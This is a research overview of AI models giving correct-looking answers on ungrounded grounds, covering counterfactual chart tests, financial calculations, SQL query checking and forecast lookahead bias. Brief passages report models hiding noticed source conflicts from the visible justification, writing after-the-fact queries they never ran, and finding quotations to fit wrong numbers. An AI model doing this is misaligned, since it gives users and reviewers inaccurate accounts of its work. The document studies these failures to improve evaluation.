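Their own system prompts the model for its own knowledge, estimates how reliable that knowledge is, and combines it with a value of π that the user sets. With a Qwen model, the system scored 45.3 on their benchmark, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. The advantage depends on the model having useful knowledge. On legal questions, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, while the same model scored 11.4 by just reading the source. These tests used text and databases of facts, and the approach would need testing on charts.

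### Why the conflict should be in the answer

When a chart contradicts a well-known fact, an analyst usually needs to know about the contradiction more than they need the correct answer. For example, swapped labels might make Mars look larger than Jupiter. If a model asked which planet is larger answers only "Jupiter", the analyst doesn't learn about the labels and may publish the chart. If it answers only "Mars", the error goes into the text as well. A useful answer would be that the chart shows Mars as larger, that Jupiter is actually larger, and that the labels may be swapped.

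This also addresses the doubt about π. The analyst can look up where the data came from, which the model often can't do, and decide whether a doubled revenue figure is real or a mistake. Pham Van and Tran's system already writes an answer in "two voices", one for the source and one for the model's knowledge, before it gives a conclusion.

CVLAT couldn't measure this behavior, because the models had to reply with a letter. "Omit" was the only way to express doubt, and the published results group "Omit" responses with wrong answers.

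Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, measured how often models mention that a source conflicts with what they know, using documents instead of charts. They wrote false documents about psychology, economics and health, and used only questions that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. The models had to give a short justification along with a multiple-choice answer. Across these questions and two older test sets, the models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their responses.

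Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models mentioned the conflict between the chart and the well-known fact substantially more often in their written reasoning than in the justification a user would see. GPT-5.4 reported conflicts most often.

In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document, the models almost always flagged the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. An analyst would spot a giant Mars without help but could easily miss a revenue bar that is 10% too high, so they need more help with the plausible errors. Models also sometimes reported a conflict when the document was correct, and users would learn to ignore the warnings if too many were false. Luo and colleagues gave the models no standing instruction to report conflicts, so we don't know how much one would help.

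An analyst who has the data behind a chart can use one of the controls from Lee and colleagues by redrawing the chart with "A" and "B" in place of the names and asking the question again in a new conversation. If the answer changes from "Jupiter" to the bubble that represents Mars, the names were influencing the model. The check misses errors unrelated to names, such as reading two bars as 4 million too low each. When the chart agrees with the facts, the check also can't show whether the model read the answer or recalled it, because a model that recalled it the first time may read the chart correctly the second time. Finding out requires changing the data, but the new values can be plausible, like those *Chartographer* uses to redraw published charts.

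## Published charts redrawn with new data

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, the Vector Institute and Layer 6 AI developed *Chartographer*, a method that turns a published chart into counterfactual charts with new but plausible values that don't contradict well-known facts. They then ask the same question about each one. Programmers can test a database query in a similar way by running it on altered data.

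### From one chart to ten

The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turns the image of the chart into a set of data and a Python program that draws it.
2. The program redraws the chart with the same data. GPT-5.2 compares the result with the original and corrects it up to five times, and people review the cases it can't settle.
3. GPT-5.2 writes a second program that generates ten new sets of data for the chart. These have to change its values, rankings or trends, not just add small random differences.
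4. A third program computes the answer to the question from each new set of data. The question changes only if the new data would make it unanswerable.

The faithful redrawing from the second step is a control. If a model does worse on it than on the original, the redrawing itself must have made the chart harder.

The researchers applied this to 440 questions about 321 charts from three benchmarks:

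- ChartQA (150 questions) has ordinary charts from four websites. People wrote half of its test questions and a model generated the other half, according to *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024).
- CharXiv (148 questions), by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), has charts from scientific papers, often with several panels.
- ChartMuseum (142 questions) has charts from 184 websites. Thirteen researchers wrote its questions by hand to test difficult reasoning, as Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChartMuseum*, explain. People answer 93% of them correctly.

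Another 14 charts were too dense or too unusual to redraw reliably, so the results don't cover charts such as complex flow diagrams.

### Accuracy on the new charts

Nine proprietary and six open models answered every question about the original chart, the faithful redrawing and the ten new versions. The average accuracies were:

| Models and source | Original | Same data, redrawn | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
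| Proprietary, ChartQA | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| Proprietary, CharXiv | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| Proprietary, ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| Open, ChartQA | 83.1% | 82.7% | 78.4% |
| Open, CharXiv | 35.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% |
| Open, ChartMuseum | 27.5% | 26.7% | 23.5% |

On ChartMuseum, the proprietary models were about as accurate on the faithful redrawings as on the originals, so redrawing doesn't explain the 12-point drop in accuracy on new data. The drop was statistically significant for seven of the nine. It was smaller for the open models, which were less accurate to begin with.

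On ChartQA, the proprietary models lost only 3 points. On CharXiv, they did slightly better on the charts with new data than on the originals, but 3.4 points worse than on the faithful redrawings. The redrawn charts seem to be easier to read, probably because the program draws them cleanly and at high resolution. Shrinking the redrawn ChartMuseum charts to 75% of their size lowered the average accuracy of five GPT models from 53.5% to 51.3%, almost exactly their score on the originals. The sharper pictures may therefore have offset a small loss on CharXiv.

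### After a correct first answer

An average can stay the same while a model loses some questions and gains others. The researchers therefore also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. For the proprietary models, the results on the new versions were:

| Source | Right answer | Different wrong answer | Old answer, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
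| CharXiv | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |

The models failed on more than a quarter of the new versions of CharXiv questions they had originally answered correctly. They made up for this by correctly answering more than 40% of the new versions of questions they had originally got wrong.

The 9.4% for ChartMuseum understates how often models repeat an answer, because new data sometimes leave the right answer unchanged. In those cases, a model that repeats its old answer counts as right, so the 57.9% includes some answers that a model could have given from memory.

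Many of the failures would also have happened without new data, because the models are inconsistent. Together, the 15 models gave 959 correct answers to the original ChartMuseum questions. On the faithful redrawings, which showed the same data, they got 744 of these right (78%). They also got 213 questions right that they had missed on the originals, so the redrawings weren't harder overall. With the models weighted in the same way, they were right on about 55% of the versions with new data. Their failure rate on these was therefore about 45%, roughly twice the 22% on unchanged data.

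Questions selected because the model's first answer was correct also include some that it got right by luck, and luck on one chart doesn't make it more likely to be right on the next. Those lucky answers are ungrounded, but they don't mean that the model remembered anything.

### The "Time Wasters" chart

One ChartMuseum chart shows the activities in a person's life as colored bands along an age axis. Red bands mark "Time Wasters", and the question is which lasted longest. On the original chart, the answer is watching TV. In one new version, another activity lasts longer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answer "Watching TV".

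Claude's written reasoning about the original chart has TV starting at age 1 or 2 and continuing to 32. For the new chart, it has TV starting at about 3 or 4 and again continuing to 32, which fits the original chart better than the new one. GPT-5.4 explains both answers in nearly the same words, saying that TV covers the widest range of ages, from early childhood into adulthood.

The models might remember the published chart, but they could also have misread the new one, because its overall shape is similar and its bands have no marked endpoints. They could also have guessed from general knowledge, since TV is a plausible answer for the pastime that lasts longest. Claude's text also isn't a plain copy, since it gives a later starting age for TV and adds going to concerts, which it hadn't listed among the red activities on the original.

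The correct answers about the original chart also contain at least one misreading, since Claude's and Gemini's readings conflict. Claude lists video games and TV as the red activities and has TV starting at 1 or 2, while Gemini lists TV and concerts and has TV starting at about 6. TV's band was probably so much longer than the others that an error of several years didn't change the answer.

### How much is memory?

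The researchers looked for signs of memory across many charts by comparing the reasoning each model wrote for the original chart with the reasoning it wrote for the new version. GPT-4.1 mini rated how much the second text reused specific claims from the first, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Score when it repeated the old answer | Score when it gave a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 59.2 |
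| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 65.7 |

The gap is large, but we would expect a gap even if the models had no memory of the chart. Two texts that argue for "Watching TV" will make similar claims, while a text that argues for a different activity has to make different ones. The models answered each chart separately, so they couldn't copy from their earlier text.

A fairer test would use the ten new versions, none of which the model can have seen in training. Researchers could take one that the model answered correctly and count how often it repeats that answer on the other nine. If the model repeats the answer to the published chart more often than that, memory becomes a much better explanation.

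The researchers also repeated the ChartMuseum test twice with five GPT models. In the first run, they found 321 cases in which a model answered the original correctly but got at least one new version wrong. The same pattern appeared in both later runs in 216 of these cases (67.3%). This is weaker evidence of a lasting problem than it seems, because the model could get a different version wrong each time. A model with a random 10% chance of error on each version would get at least one of ten wrong in 65% of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). The overall drop in accuracy is better supported, since every model did worse on the new data than on the originals in all three runs. But the models could have done worse because they had memorized the originals or because the new charts were harder.

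Anthropic tested for memorization on CharXiv more directly when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 6*, a summary of the company's results, reports that most of the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* describes how Anthropic altered the questions or images by hand while keeping the difficulty about the same. A model that relied on memorized answers should have done worse on the altered versions, but Mythos Preview scored 85.1% on them and 83.2% on the originals. So, at least on CharXiv, a model can have a benchmark's answers in its training data without gaining much from them.

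Models score lower on newly written questions. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, GPT-6 Astra scores 95.8% on CharXiv and 85.1% on an extended set for which the company wrote 150 new tasks. GPT-5.4, the strongest model on CharXiv in the redrawing study, scores 93.4% and 82.7% in Mercor's tests. Memorization could explain some of the gap, but the new tasks may be harder. Mercor sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have weaknesses.

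### A harder chart or an ungrounded first answer?

Chartographer can't separate these two explanations when a model fails on a new version. Another ChartMuseum chart shows an index of metals prices, and the question is when it peaked. One new version moves the peak from May 2024, which is labeled on the axis, to December 2024, which isn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the nearby label "Nov", while GPT-5.4 correctly worked out the missing month. Claude and Gemini could have read the original correctly and still failed here, because the new chart also requires working out an unlabeled month.

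Counting questions can get harder too. One CharXiv question is how many steps separate two points on a staircase-shaped line. The new data raise the answer from 4 to 6, which gives a model more chances to miscount.

Using a program to compute the new answers could also create difficult cases. ChartMuseum chose questions with clear answers, and a reviewer checked each one. The program picks the longest band from the new data, even if it is only slightly longer than the next one. The researchers checked all the faithful ChartMuseum redrawings and judged 138 of the 142 questions to be about as difficult as before, but this audit did not cover the redrawings with new data. Having people answer a sample of the new versions would show how much harder they are.

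In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) drew 500 plain bar charts and asked two small open models for the values of individual bars. The charts used made-up names, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, such as the height of the bar or the order of the legend. The models answered both the original and the changed chart correctly in about 95% of these pairs. On ChartMuseum, one of the two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right on only 37.2% of the new versions after answering the original correctly. Its results on the plain charts show that it can update its answer when the chart is easy enough.

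Changing the axis scale caused far more errors. Qwen got both charts right in 72% of these pairs, and the other model, InternVL3.5-8B, did so in 85%. The names were meaningless and the charts were new, so the models had nothing to recall. A model can therefore read one chart correctly and fail on an altered version for purely visual reasons.

### Printed numbers and marks

A model can get a bar's value by reading a number printed above it, which is mostly reading text. It can also compare the top of the bar with the axis, which requires judging the position of a mark, meaning a bar, line, point or other shape that represents data.

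ChartMuseum's authors labelled each question by the kind of reasoning it needs. After a correct answer to the original, the proprietary models were right on the new versions at these rates:

| What the question relies on | Right on new versions |
|---|---|
| Mainly text, including printed numbers | 78.7% |
| Either text or marks | 62.0% |
| Both text and marks | 53.2% |
| Mainly marks | 46.0% |

One easy example uses a chart with each political party's number of seats printed on it. New data change the answer from 47 to 72, and all the models shown in the paper get it right. They only have to find the new numbers and do a simple calculation.

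Questions about marks probably also have more first answers that are correct by luck. In the original tests by Tang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53.3% of the mainly visual questions right. Every question has at least four possible answers. If they all had exactly four, the correction for guessing would attribute up to 29% of those correct answers to luck.

The difference between reading text and reading marks helps explain why the loss on ChartQA was so small. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy out all the text on each chart, including any printed values, and then answer the questions from that text alone. It got 74.1% of the ChartQA questions right, compared with 87.4% with the images. On ChartMuseum, its accuracy fell from 61.3% with the images to 15.2% with only the text. A high score on ChartQA, even with new data, is therefore weak evidence that a model can read unlabelled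 bars.

In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 50 charts twice, once with the values printed and once without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the data. Its answers were off by an average of 1.3–1.8% with the printed values and 7.2–7.4% without them, which exceeds the usual 5% tolerance. *ChartAgent* also reports that the accuracy of general vision-language models drops sharply when researchers remove the annotations from charts.

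These errors are hard for a user to notice because a value that is 7% too high looks plausible, and the table around it usually has the right structure. In another test by He and colleagues, Gemini produced a table with the correct rows and columns for 97% of 200 charts.

### Trying it on your own chart

Anyone who made a chart in a spreadsheet can run a small version of this test. In the population chart, they could lower Germany's bar from 84 to 70 million, leave Italy's at 59 million, and ask the model for the difference in a new conversation. The right answer is now 11 million. If the answer is still 25 million, the model probably recalled the populations or misread the new bar.

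It helps to try several values and to keep the new bars about as easy to read as the old ones. If Germany's bar originally ended on a gridline, for example, the new one should too. A test of whether the model can read bar heights should also leave the printed numbers off the bars.

The test catches many errors that cancel by coincidence, like those on the measuring cylinder, because they rarely cancel again with different data. It misses errors that cancel every time, such as reading both bars 4 million too low, unless the user also asks for the two heights.

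## Financial tables and databases: wrong calculations that return the right number

A model can also reach the right number for a bad reason when there is no image to misread. In *FinQA* (2021), Chen, Chen and colleagues give an example from a company report. The report lists 762 unvested shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, with an average value of 42 per share in both years. The question is by what percentage their total value changed. The reference calculation multiplies shares by value for each year and compares the products:

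(713 × 42 − 762 × 42) / (762 × 42) = −6.4%.

The model left out the value per share and compared only the number of shares:

(713 − 762) / 762 = −6.4%.

The two results agree only because the value per share stayed the same. If it had risen to 45 in 2010, the total value would have grown by 0.3%, but the model's method would still have given −6.4%.

### Two scores for one answer

Eleven finance professionals wrote FinQA's 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large US companies. For each question they also wrote a reference program, a calculation of up to five steps such as subtracting or dividing numbers or averaging a table row. Most of the models in the study also write a program, which a computer runs to get the answer.

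This makes two scores possible. Execution accuracy is the same as final-answer accuracy. Program accuracy is the share of questions where the model's program is mathematically equivalent to the reference program, so a + b counts the same as b + a.

| | Number matches | Calculation matches | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2021 | 61.24% | 58.86% | 2.38 |
| Finance professionals | 91.16% | 87.49% | 3.67 |
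| Crowd workers | 50.68% | 48.17% | 2.51 |

The gap between the best model's two scores comes to about 27 of the 1,147 test questions. Chen and colleagues point out that both scores are biased, so these 27 answers may not all be lucky. Execution accuracy overstates performance because a model sometimes reaches the right number by chance, and program accuracy understates it because a question can have several correct programs. For example, an analyst can find a company's operating costs by adding up the cost lines or by subtracting operating income from revenue. Both methods are valid, but they use different numbers, so program accuracy counts whichever one differs from the reference as wrong.

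About 4% of the professionals' right numbers came with a calculation that didn't match the reference program, almost exactly the same share as the model's (3.67/91.16 for the professionals and 2.38/61.24 for the model). Trained accountants are unlikely to get the right number by luck as often as a 2021 language model, so valid alternative calculations and faulty reference programs probably explain many of these mismatches.

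Program accuracy can also miss errors, because FinQA's programs record numbers and not the cells they came from. In the share example, a program that used the 2009 value per share for both years would look the same as the correct one, since both cells contain 42.

Newer studies often omit the program score. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) scores FinQA on the number alone, as does *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which accepts an answer within 2% of the key under any of five scale conventions. Allowing for scale is reasonable because the key often contains 0.064 where a model writes 6.4%, and 58–61% of the accepted answers needed rescaling. But the same rule can accept an answer that is actually wrong by a factor of 100. Studies that still score programs also differ in how they do it. *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*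 (2026) requires the program's text to match the reference exactly, so its gap between answer and program scores isn't comparable with FinQA's.

### Right digits, wrong meaning

Several studies from 2026 check where a number came from. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each number in an answer gets three verdicts:

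- Value: do the digits and the arithmetic match the source?
- Binding: does the number refer to the company, item, period, unit and scope that the answer states?
- Support: does the cited document back both the number and its meaning?

One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, copied correctly from a filing. But 256 was the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645. The answer passes on value but fails on binding, which the paper calls "right number, wrong account". This error affected 6.2% of the scored numbers from Claude, 5.3% from GPT and 14.9% from DeepSeek.

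Most answers that fail on binding are also wrong, so an ordinary answer key would catch them. The few that match the key are the ungrounded correct answers. Claude gave 5 of these, GPT 2 and DeepSeek 30, or between 0.1% and 1.9% of each model's scored numbers. Most were about executives' deferred pay, where the model used the wrong period. A financial analyst reviewed a sample of the verdicts and found that about a fifth of the binding failures were mistakes by the scoring program, so the true counts may be lower.

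These rates are far below the 34% and 45% that earlier sections reported for figures and puzzles. A filing contains thousands of different numbers, so a wrong cell rarely holds the right value, and there are no answer options to guess from.

A simpler check is to ask the model to quote its source. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about company filings. The models had to name the page and quote the text that contained their number. A program checked that the quotation was on the page and that the number was in it. Depending on the model and the setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every check. When the models answered directly, 57% of these errors were in the scale or unit, and 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column.

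One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. The line in the filing reads (1,496), 636, (2,874), 3,145. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the line accurately but answered −2,874, when the value in the correct column was 3,145. The quotation check doesn't distinguish between columns, so it would accept a right number from the wrong column if both columns held the same value, as they did with the two 42s. Nandula suggests making models quote the column heading and the statement of units too.

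When an answer failed a check, the model could try again. Accuracy then rose by up to 3.9 points, but the number of wrong answers that passed the check never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. Sometimes a model kept its wrong number and found a line that contained it.

Another approach is to recalculate the answer independently. *FormaFin* (2026) uses a small model to write an explicit formula for each question about loan covenants (conditions that a borrower has to meet), and flags another model's answer if it differs from the formula's result. This caught 95.6–99.7% of the other models' errors, and 99.0–99.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. Because the check compares only the answers, it would also accept a right number that came from a wrong calculation, but the user can at least inspect the formula.

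### A query that works until January

Companies keep much of their financial data in databases, and people increasingly have AI models write the queries, usually in SQL. The models have become good at this. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), an Opus model correctly answered 92.1% of a set of new questions about data from July 2026 or later, although the questions often named the columns to use.

A query is better evidence of how an assistant got its answer than written reasoning is, because the query is the calculation the database runs. But a query with an error in it can still return the right number.

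Suppose a company sets up a new sales table in January 2025. In December, a manager asks for total sales in 2025. The correct query is

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE year = 2025`

but the model writes

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales`

without the year filter. Every row in the table is from 2025, so both queries return €4.20 million. The manager saves the second one for the annual report.

| Date | 2026 sales in the table | With the filter | Without the filter | Error |
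|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | €0 | €4.20 million | €4.20 million | 0% |
| 10 January 2026 | €0.10 million | €4.20 million | €4.30 million | +2.4% |
| 31 March 2026 | €1.10 million | €4.20 million | €5.30 million | +26% |

The query was already wrong in December, but its result that month could not have revealed the error. Even the January result would fall within the usual 5% tolerance. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes the same problem in a query that leaves out a salary condition. The omission doesn't change the result if everyone in the test data earns enough to meet the condition.

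Missing values cause a similar problem with averages. *VeriPIE* (2026) has a rule that flags a model for using `AVG(x)` when the question specifies `SUM(x)/COUNT(*)`. The two agree as long as every row has a value. If three invoice amounts are 100, 200 and blank, `AVG(x)` gives 150 because it skips the blank, and `SUM(x)/COUNT(*)` gives 100.

A correct query can become wrong when a business definition changes. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that used to subtract refunds in the month it paid them and now subtracts them from the month of the original sale. An old query for January sales gives the right figure under the new rule until someone returns a January purchase in February. The researchers wrote 32 sets of such changes, involving refunds, tax, eligible customers and exchange-rate dates.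 In 144 cases a query didn't fit the requested definition, and in 63 of these (44%) it still returned the right number on the current data. The researchers designed the changes and the data, so the 44% doesn't estimate how often this happens in companies.

### Running the query on other databases

Two queries q and g are equivalent if

q(D) = g(D) for every database D with the same structure.

Most tests of AI-written queries run the model's query and a reference query on one database, and accept the model's query if the results match. A wrong query can therefore pass by coincidence. No general method can determine whether any two queries return the same results on every database, but testing on more databases makes a coincidence less likely.

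In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) describe how to choose which databases to add. They start by making small changes to the reference query, such as replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34", swapping a column name or dropping a condition. This gives an average of 94 "neighbor" queries, nearly all of them wrong. They then fill databases with random values, mixing in the values that the reference query mentions and others close to them. They keep a database only if the reference query and a neighbor return different results on it, and no earlier database had caught that neighbor. About 42 databases per question were enough to catch more than 99% of the neighbors.

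One neighbor of the sales query is the same query without the year filter. To catch it, the set needs a database with sales from another year, and the manager's query fails on that database.

Zhong and colleagues applied the method to 21 systems on Spider, a standard set of questions about databases. Testing queries on only the original database had raised the systems' scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and by 11.0 points on the hardest questions. For a system that scored 65%, a 6.5-point increase would mean that one in ten of its accepted queries was wrong.

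Random data can miss rare coincidences. One neighbor query counted dogs whose age was at most the average, while the reference query counted only those below it. The two return different counts only when a dog is exactly the average age, and none of the random databases had such a dog. Random data can also be impossible, such as a basketball game in which team A scored more points but didn't win. A query that used the score to identify the winner would then fail, even though it would work on real games.

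### Searching for a database that tells two queries apart

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for such a database directly. It translates both queries into logical constraints and adds the constraint that their results differ. A program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. For the sales queries, a single row would be enough, such as a €100 sale from 2024. The search begins with tables of at most one row and goes up to five. If it finds a database, the researchers run both queries on it to confirm the difference. If it finds none, the queries have been shown to be equivalent only up to the size searched.

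They applied this to ten systems on BIRD, a set of 1,533 questions. Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points, and the first-ranked system dropped to fourth. The search also covers part of Spider 2.0, a harder set based on business problems. In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) used a newer model on the same part and had AI models create a realistic extra database for each question.

| Study and questions | System | Accepted on the original database | No match on another database | Share |
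|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klopfenstein and colleagues, BIRD | CSC-SQL (ranked first) | 1,094 | 207 | 19% |
| Klopfenstein and colleagues, Spider 2.0 | GPT-5 | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| Habibollah and Rafiei, Spider 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | 54 | up to 19 | up to 35% |

The GPT-5 figure is probably too low, because the solver could handle only about half of its queries. The GPT-5.4 figure for the full method ranges from 14 to 19 queries, depending on which model created the databases.

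### When the reference query is the wrong one

A mismatch shows that two queries differ, but not which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen mismatches from the top-ranked system. The AI's query was wrong in 26% of them, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In the other 64%, the reference query, which serves as the answer key, was wrong.

If 26% of the 207 mismatches were the AI's fault, about 54 of the 1,094 accepted queries were wrong, which lowers the estimated error rate from 19% to 5%. With a sample of 50, the true rate could be from 3% to 7%. Agreement among systems can also help identify faulty references. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the ordinary test but differed from the reference, and the reference was at fault in 31.

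In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same share using the databases from Zhong and colleagues. An AI reviewer judged only 26.1% of the newly rejected answers to be real errors and attributed most of the others to vague questions, unrealistic test data or faulty reference queries. Two human experts then judged answers from two of the systems without seeing the test results. They judged 15–18% of the answers to be wrong among those that had passed on all the databases. If the reference query and the AI's query misinterpret the question in the same way, their results will match on any data.

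Faulty answer keys are common in these benchmarks. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* that experts found errors, including ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0. One BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. When the researchers corrected 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first.

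*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that companies usually have no reference query. The manager can still change the data, much as researchers redraw charts with new values. For example, they could add a €1 million sale dated 2024 to a copy of the sales table. Total sales for 2025 shouldn't change, and if they do, the query has no year filter. The manager doesn't need to know SQL for this, only how the change should affect the answer. But they have to think of the right change, and someone who hasn't heard about the new refund rule won't think of adding a February refund.

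### What a reviewer needs besides the number

An auditor who receives only "€4.20 million" can compare it with another total and will find that it agrees. To find the missing filter, they need the query. Other errors need other records:

| Error behind a right number | What reveals it | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Number from the wrong year or column | Cell reference with row and column headings | Compares the headings with the question |
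| Value per share left out | Formula that refers to cells | Changes the value per share and sees whether the result moves |
| Missing year filter | Query and a copy of the data | Adds a sale from another year |
| Outdated refund rule | Dated definition of the measure | Compares the query with the current rule |

The spreadsheet has to contain a live formula. If a model calculates −6.4% and pastes in the result, changing the value per share won't change the percentage, whether or not the calculation was right. With a formula such as `=(C2-B2)/B2`, where row 2 holds the share counts, a reviewer can see that the value per share is missing. The model also has to identify the cell each number came from, so that a reviewer can tell which one it used when the same number, such as 42, appears more than once.

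The records must also come from the calculation that produced the reported number. A model asked to justify a figure afterwards may write a clean query that it never ran. The reviewer should run the saved query on the saved data and confirm that it returns the reported figure. Zhu, Chen and colleagues store the request, the definition, the query, the test data and the expected and actual results together, with digital fingerprints that reveal later changes. In NumTrace, the record for each number includes its exact position in the source document, what the answer says the number refers to, and a calculation that a reviewer can repeat.

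A formula also needs a justification, since a reviewer can repeat the wrong calculation exactly. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that accepts a formula only if it comes from a recognized source, such as the company's own filing or a curated list of financial measures. Each input must match a tagged figure in the filing for the right period and unit. If anything is missing, the system gives no verdict.

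The reviewer should also check important inputs against a second source. *FinVeriQA* (2026) replaced the correct figures in the evidence with wrong ones. Checking a model's answers against the altered passages missed 65% of the wrong answers, because the passages contained the same wrong figures. Checking against an independent source missed 23%. Asking the model several times did not help, because its answers agreed with one another about as often as they had before the figures were changed, even though all of them were now wrong.

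## Economic forecasts: recalled outcomes in place of analysis

A forecast is about an event that hadn't happened when the evidence was published, so the evidence doesn't contain the right answer. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave the model Kimi-K2 the US interest rate, growth and inflation for spring 2005 and asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. They told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. In its reasoning, Kimi-K2 projected a quarter-point increase at each of eight meetings, taking the rate from 3.0% to 5.0%.

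The actual rate in May 2006 was 5.0%. A good economist could have made the same forecast in 2005 by the same reasoning. But the model's training text runs many years past 2006, so the model may have taken the rate from that text and produced an argument that led to it. Economists call this lookahead bias, the use of information from after the forecast date. It undermines backtesting, the usual way to judge a forecasting method, in which researchers try the method on past data and count how often it would have been right.

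### What GPT-4o remembered

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured GPT-4o's recall by asking it for figures without giving it any data to analyze. Their basic question gave only the name of a series and a date, for example asking for the closing value of the S&P 500 stock index on a certain day. The model's training data end in October 2023, so the researchers compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for the next 17 months.

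| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| Housing starts | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| VIX (expected stock-market volatility) | 6.7% | 21.1% |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
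| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.8% | 20.5% |

The model's average error in recalling monthly changes in US payrolls rounds to zero for the ten years before the cutoff. It was 66% for the whole period since 1990, so the model recalled recent figures far better than old ones.

The samples after the cutoff are small, with 17 months for most of the economic series and only six quarters for GDP. For some series, accuracy still fell too much to be explained by chance. GPT-4o correctly placed inflation above or below 3% in 98% of months before the cutoff and 47% after it, with a margin of error of about 24 points on the second figure.

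However, a small error doesn't always mean the model recalled the answer. When the researchers also supplied the previous two days' closing values, the S&P 500 error after the cutoff shrank from 16.9% to 0.64%, almost as low as the 0.50% before the cutoff. The index usually moves little in a day, so a model can get close by repeating yesterday's value. The direction of the change is harder to get right that way, and GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 81% of days before the cutoff to 54% after.

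The model recalled share prices more accurately for large companies than for small ones. In the ten years before the cutoff, its error on month-end prices averaged 3.2% for companies in the largest size group and 15.2% for those in the smallest. But the error also differed greatly between two famous companies, at 0.4% for Meta and 36% for Apple, whose prices in the test go back to 1990. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older data make up a smaller part of the training text. Apple's several stock splits may also contribute, because an old date can have two legitimate prices, the one traders paid that day and the one adjusted for later splits.

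Removing the date from a question may not help either. Given a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, GPT-4o named the right year 98% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For headlines from after its knowledge cutoff, the figures were 29% and 8%.

### Telling a model to forget

Researchers often tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. To test this, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only knowledge from before the end of 2010, then asked it for GDP growth in each quarter from 2011 to 2023. The result depended on whether the instruction was in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message.

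| Where the instruction was | Refusals | Answers | On the right side of 2.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 1 | 50 | 98.0% |
| User's message only | 32 | 18 | 66.7% |
| Both | 38 | 13 | 69.2% |

The paper's best-known result, that the instruction made no difference, comes from the first row. In the other two rows, the instruction clearly changed the model's behavior, but mostly by making it refuse. Refusals are of little use to an economist, because someone who really knew nothing about events after 2010 could still have offered a forecast for 2011.

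The paper also argues mathematically against relying on such instructions. Suppose the model gives a wrong figure for 2015. It may have followed the instruction and forecast badly, or it may have recalled the correct figure and imitated a forecaster from 2010. A right figure could be a good forecast or a memory. Because every answer fits both explanations, the answers alone can't show what the same model would have said without the memory. The conclusion is this pessimistic because the proof makes no assumptions about how models behave. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using these models, argues more optimistically that economists can manage the problem by choosing models and designing studies carefully.

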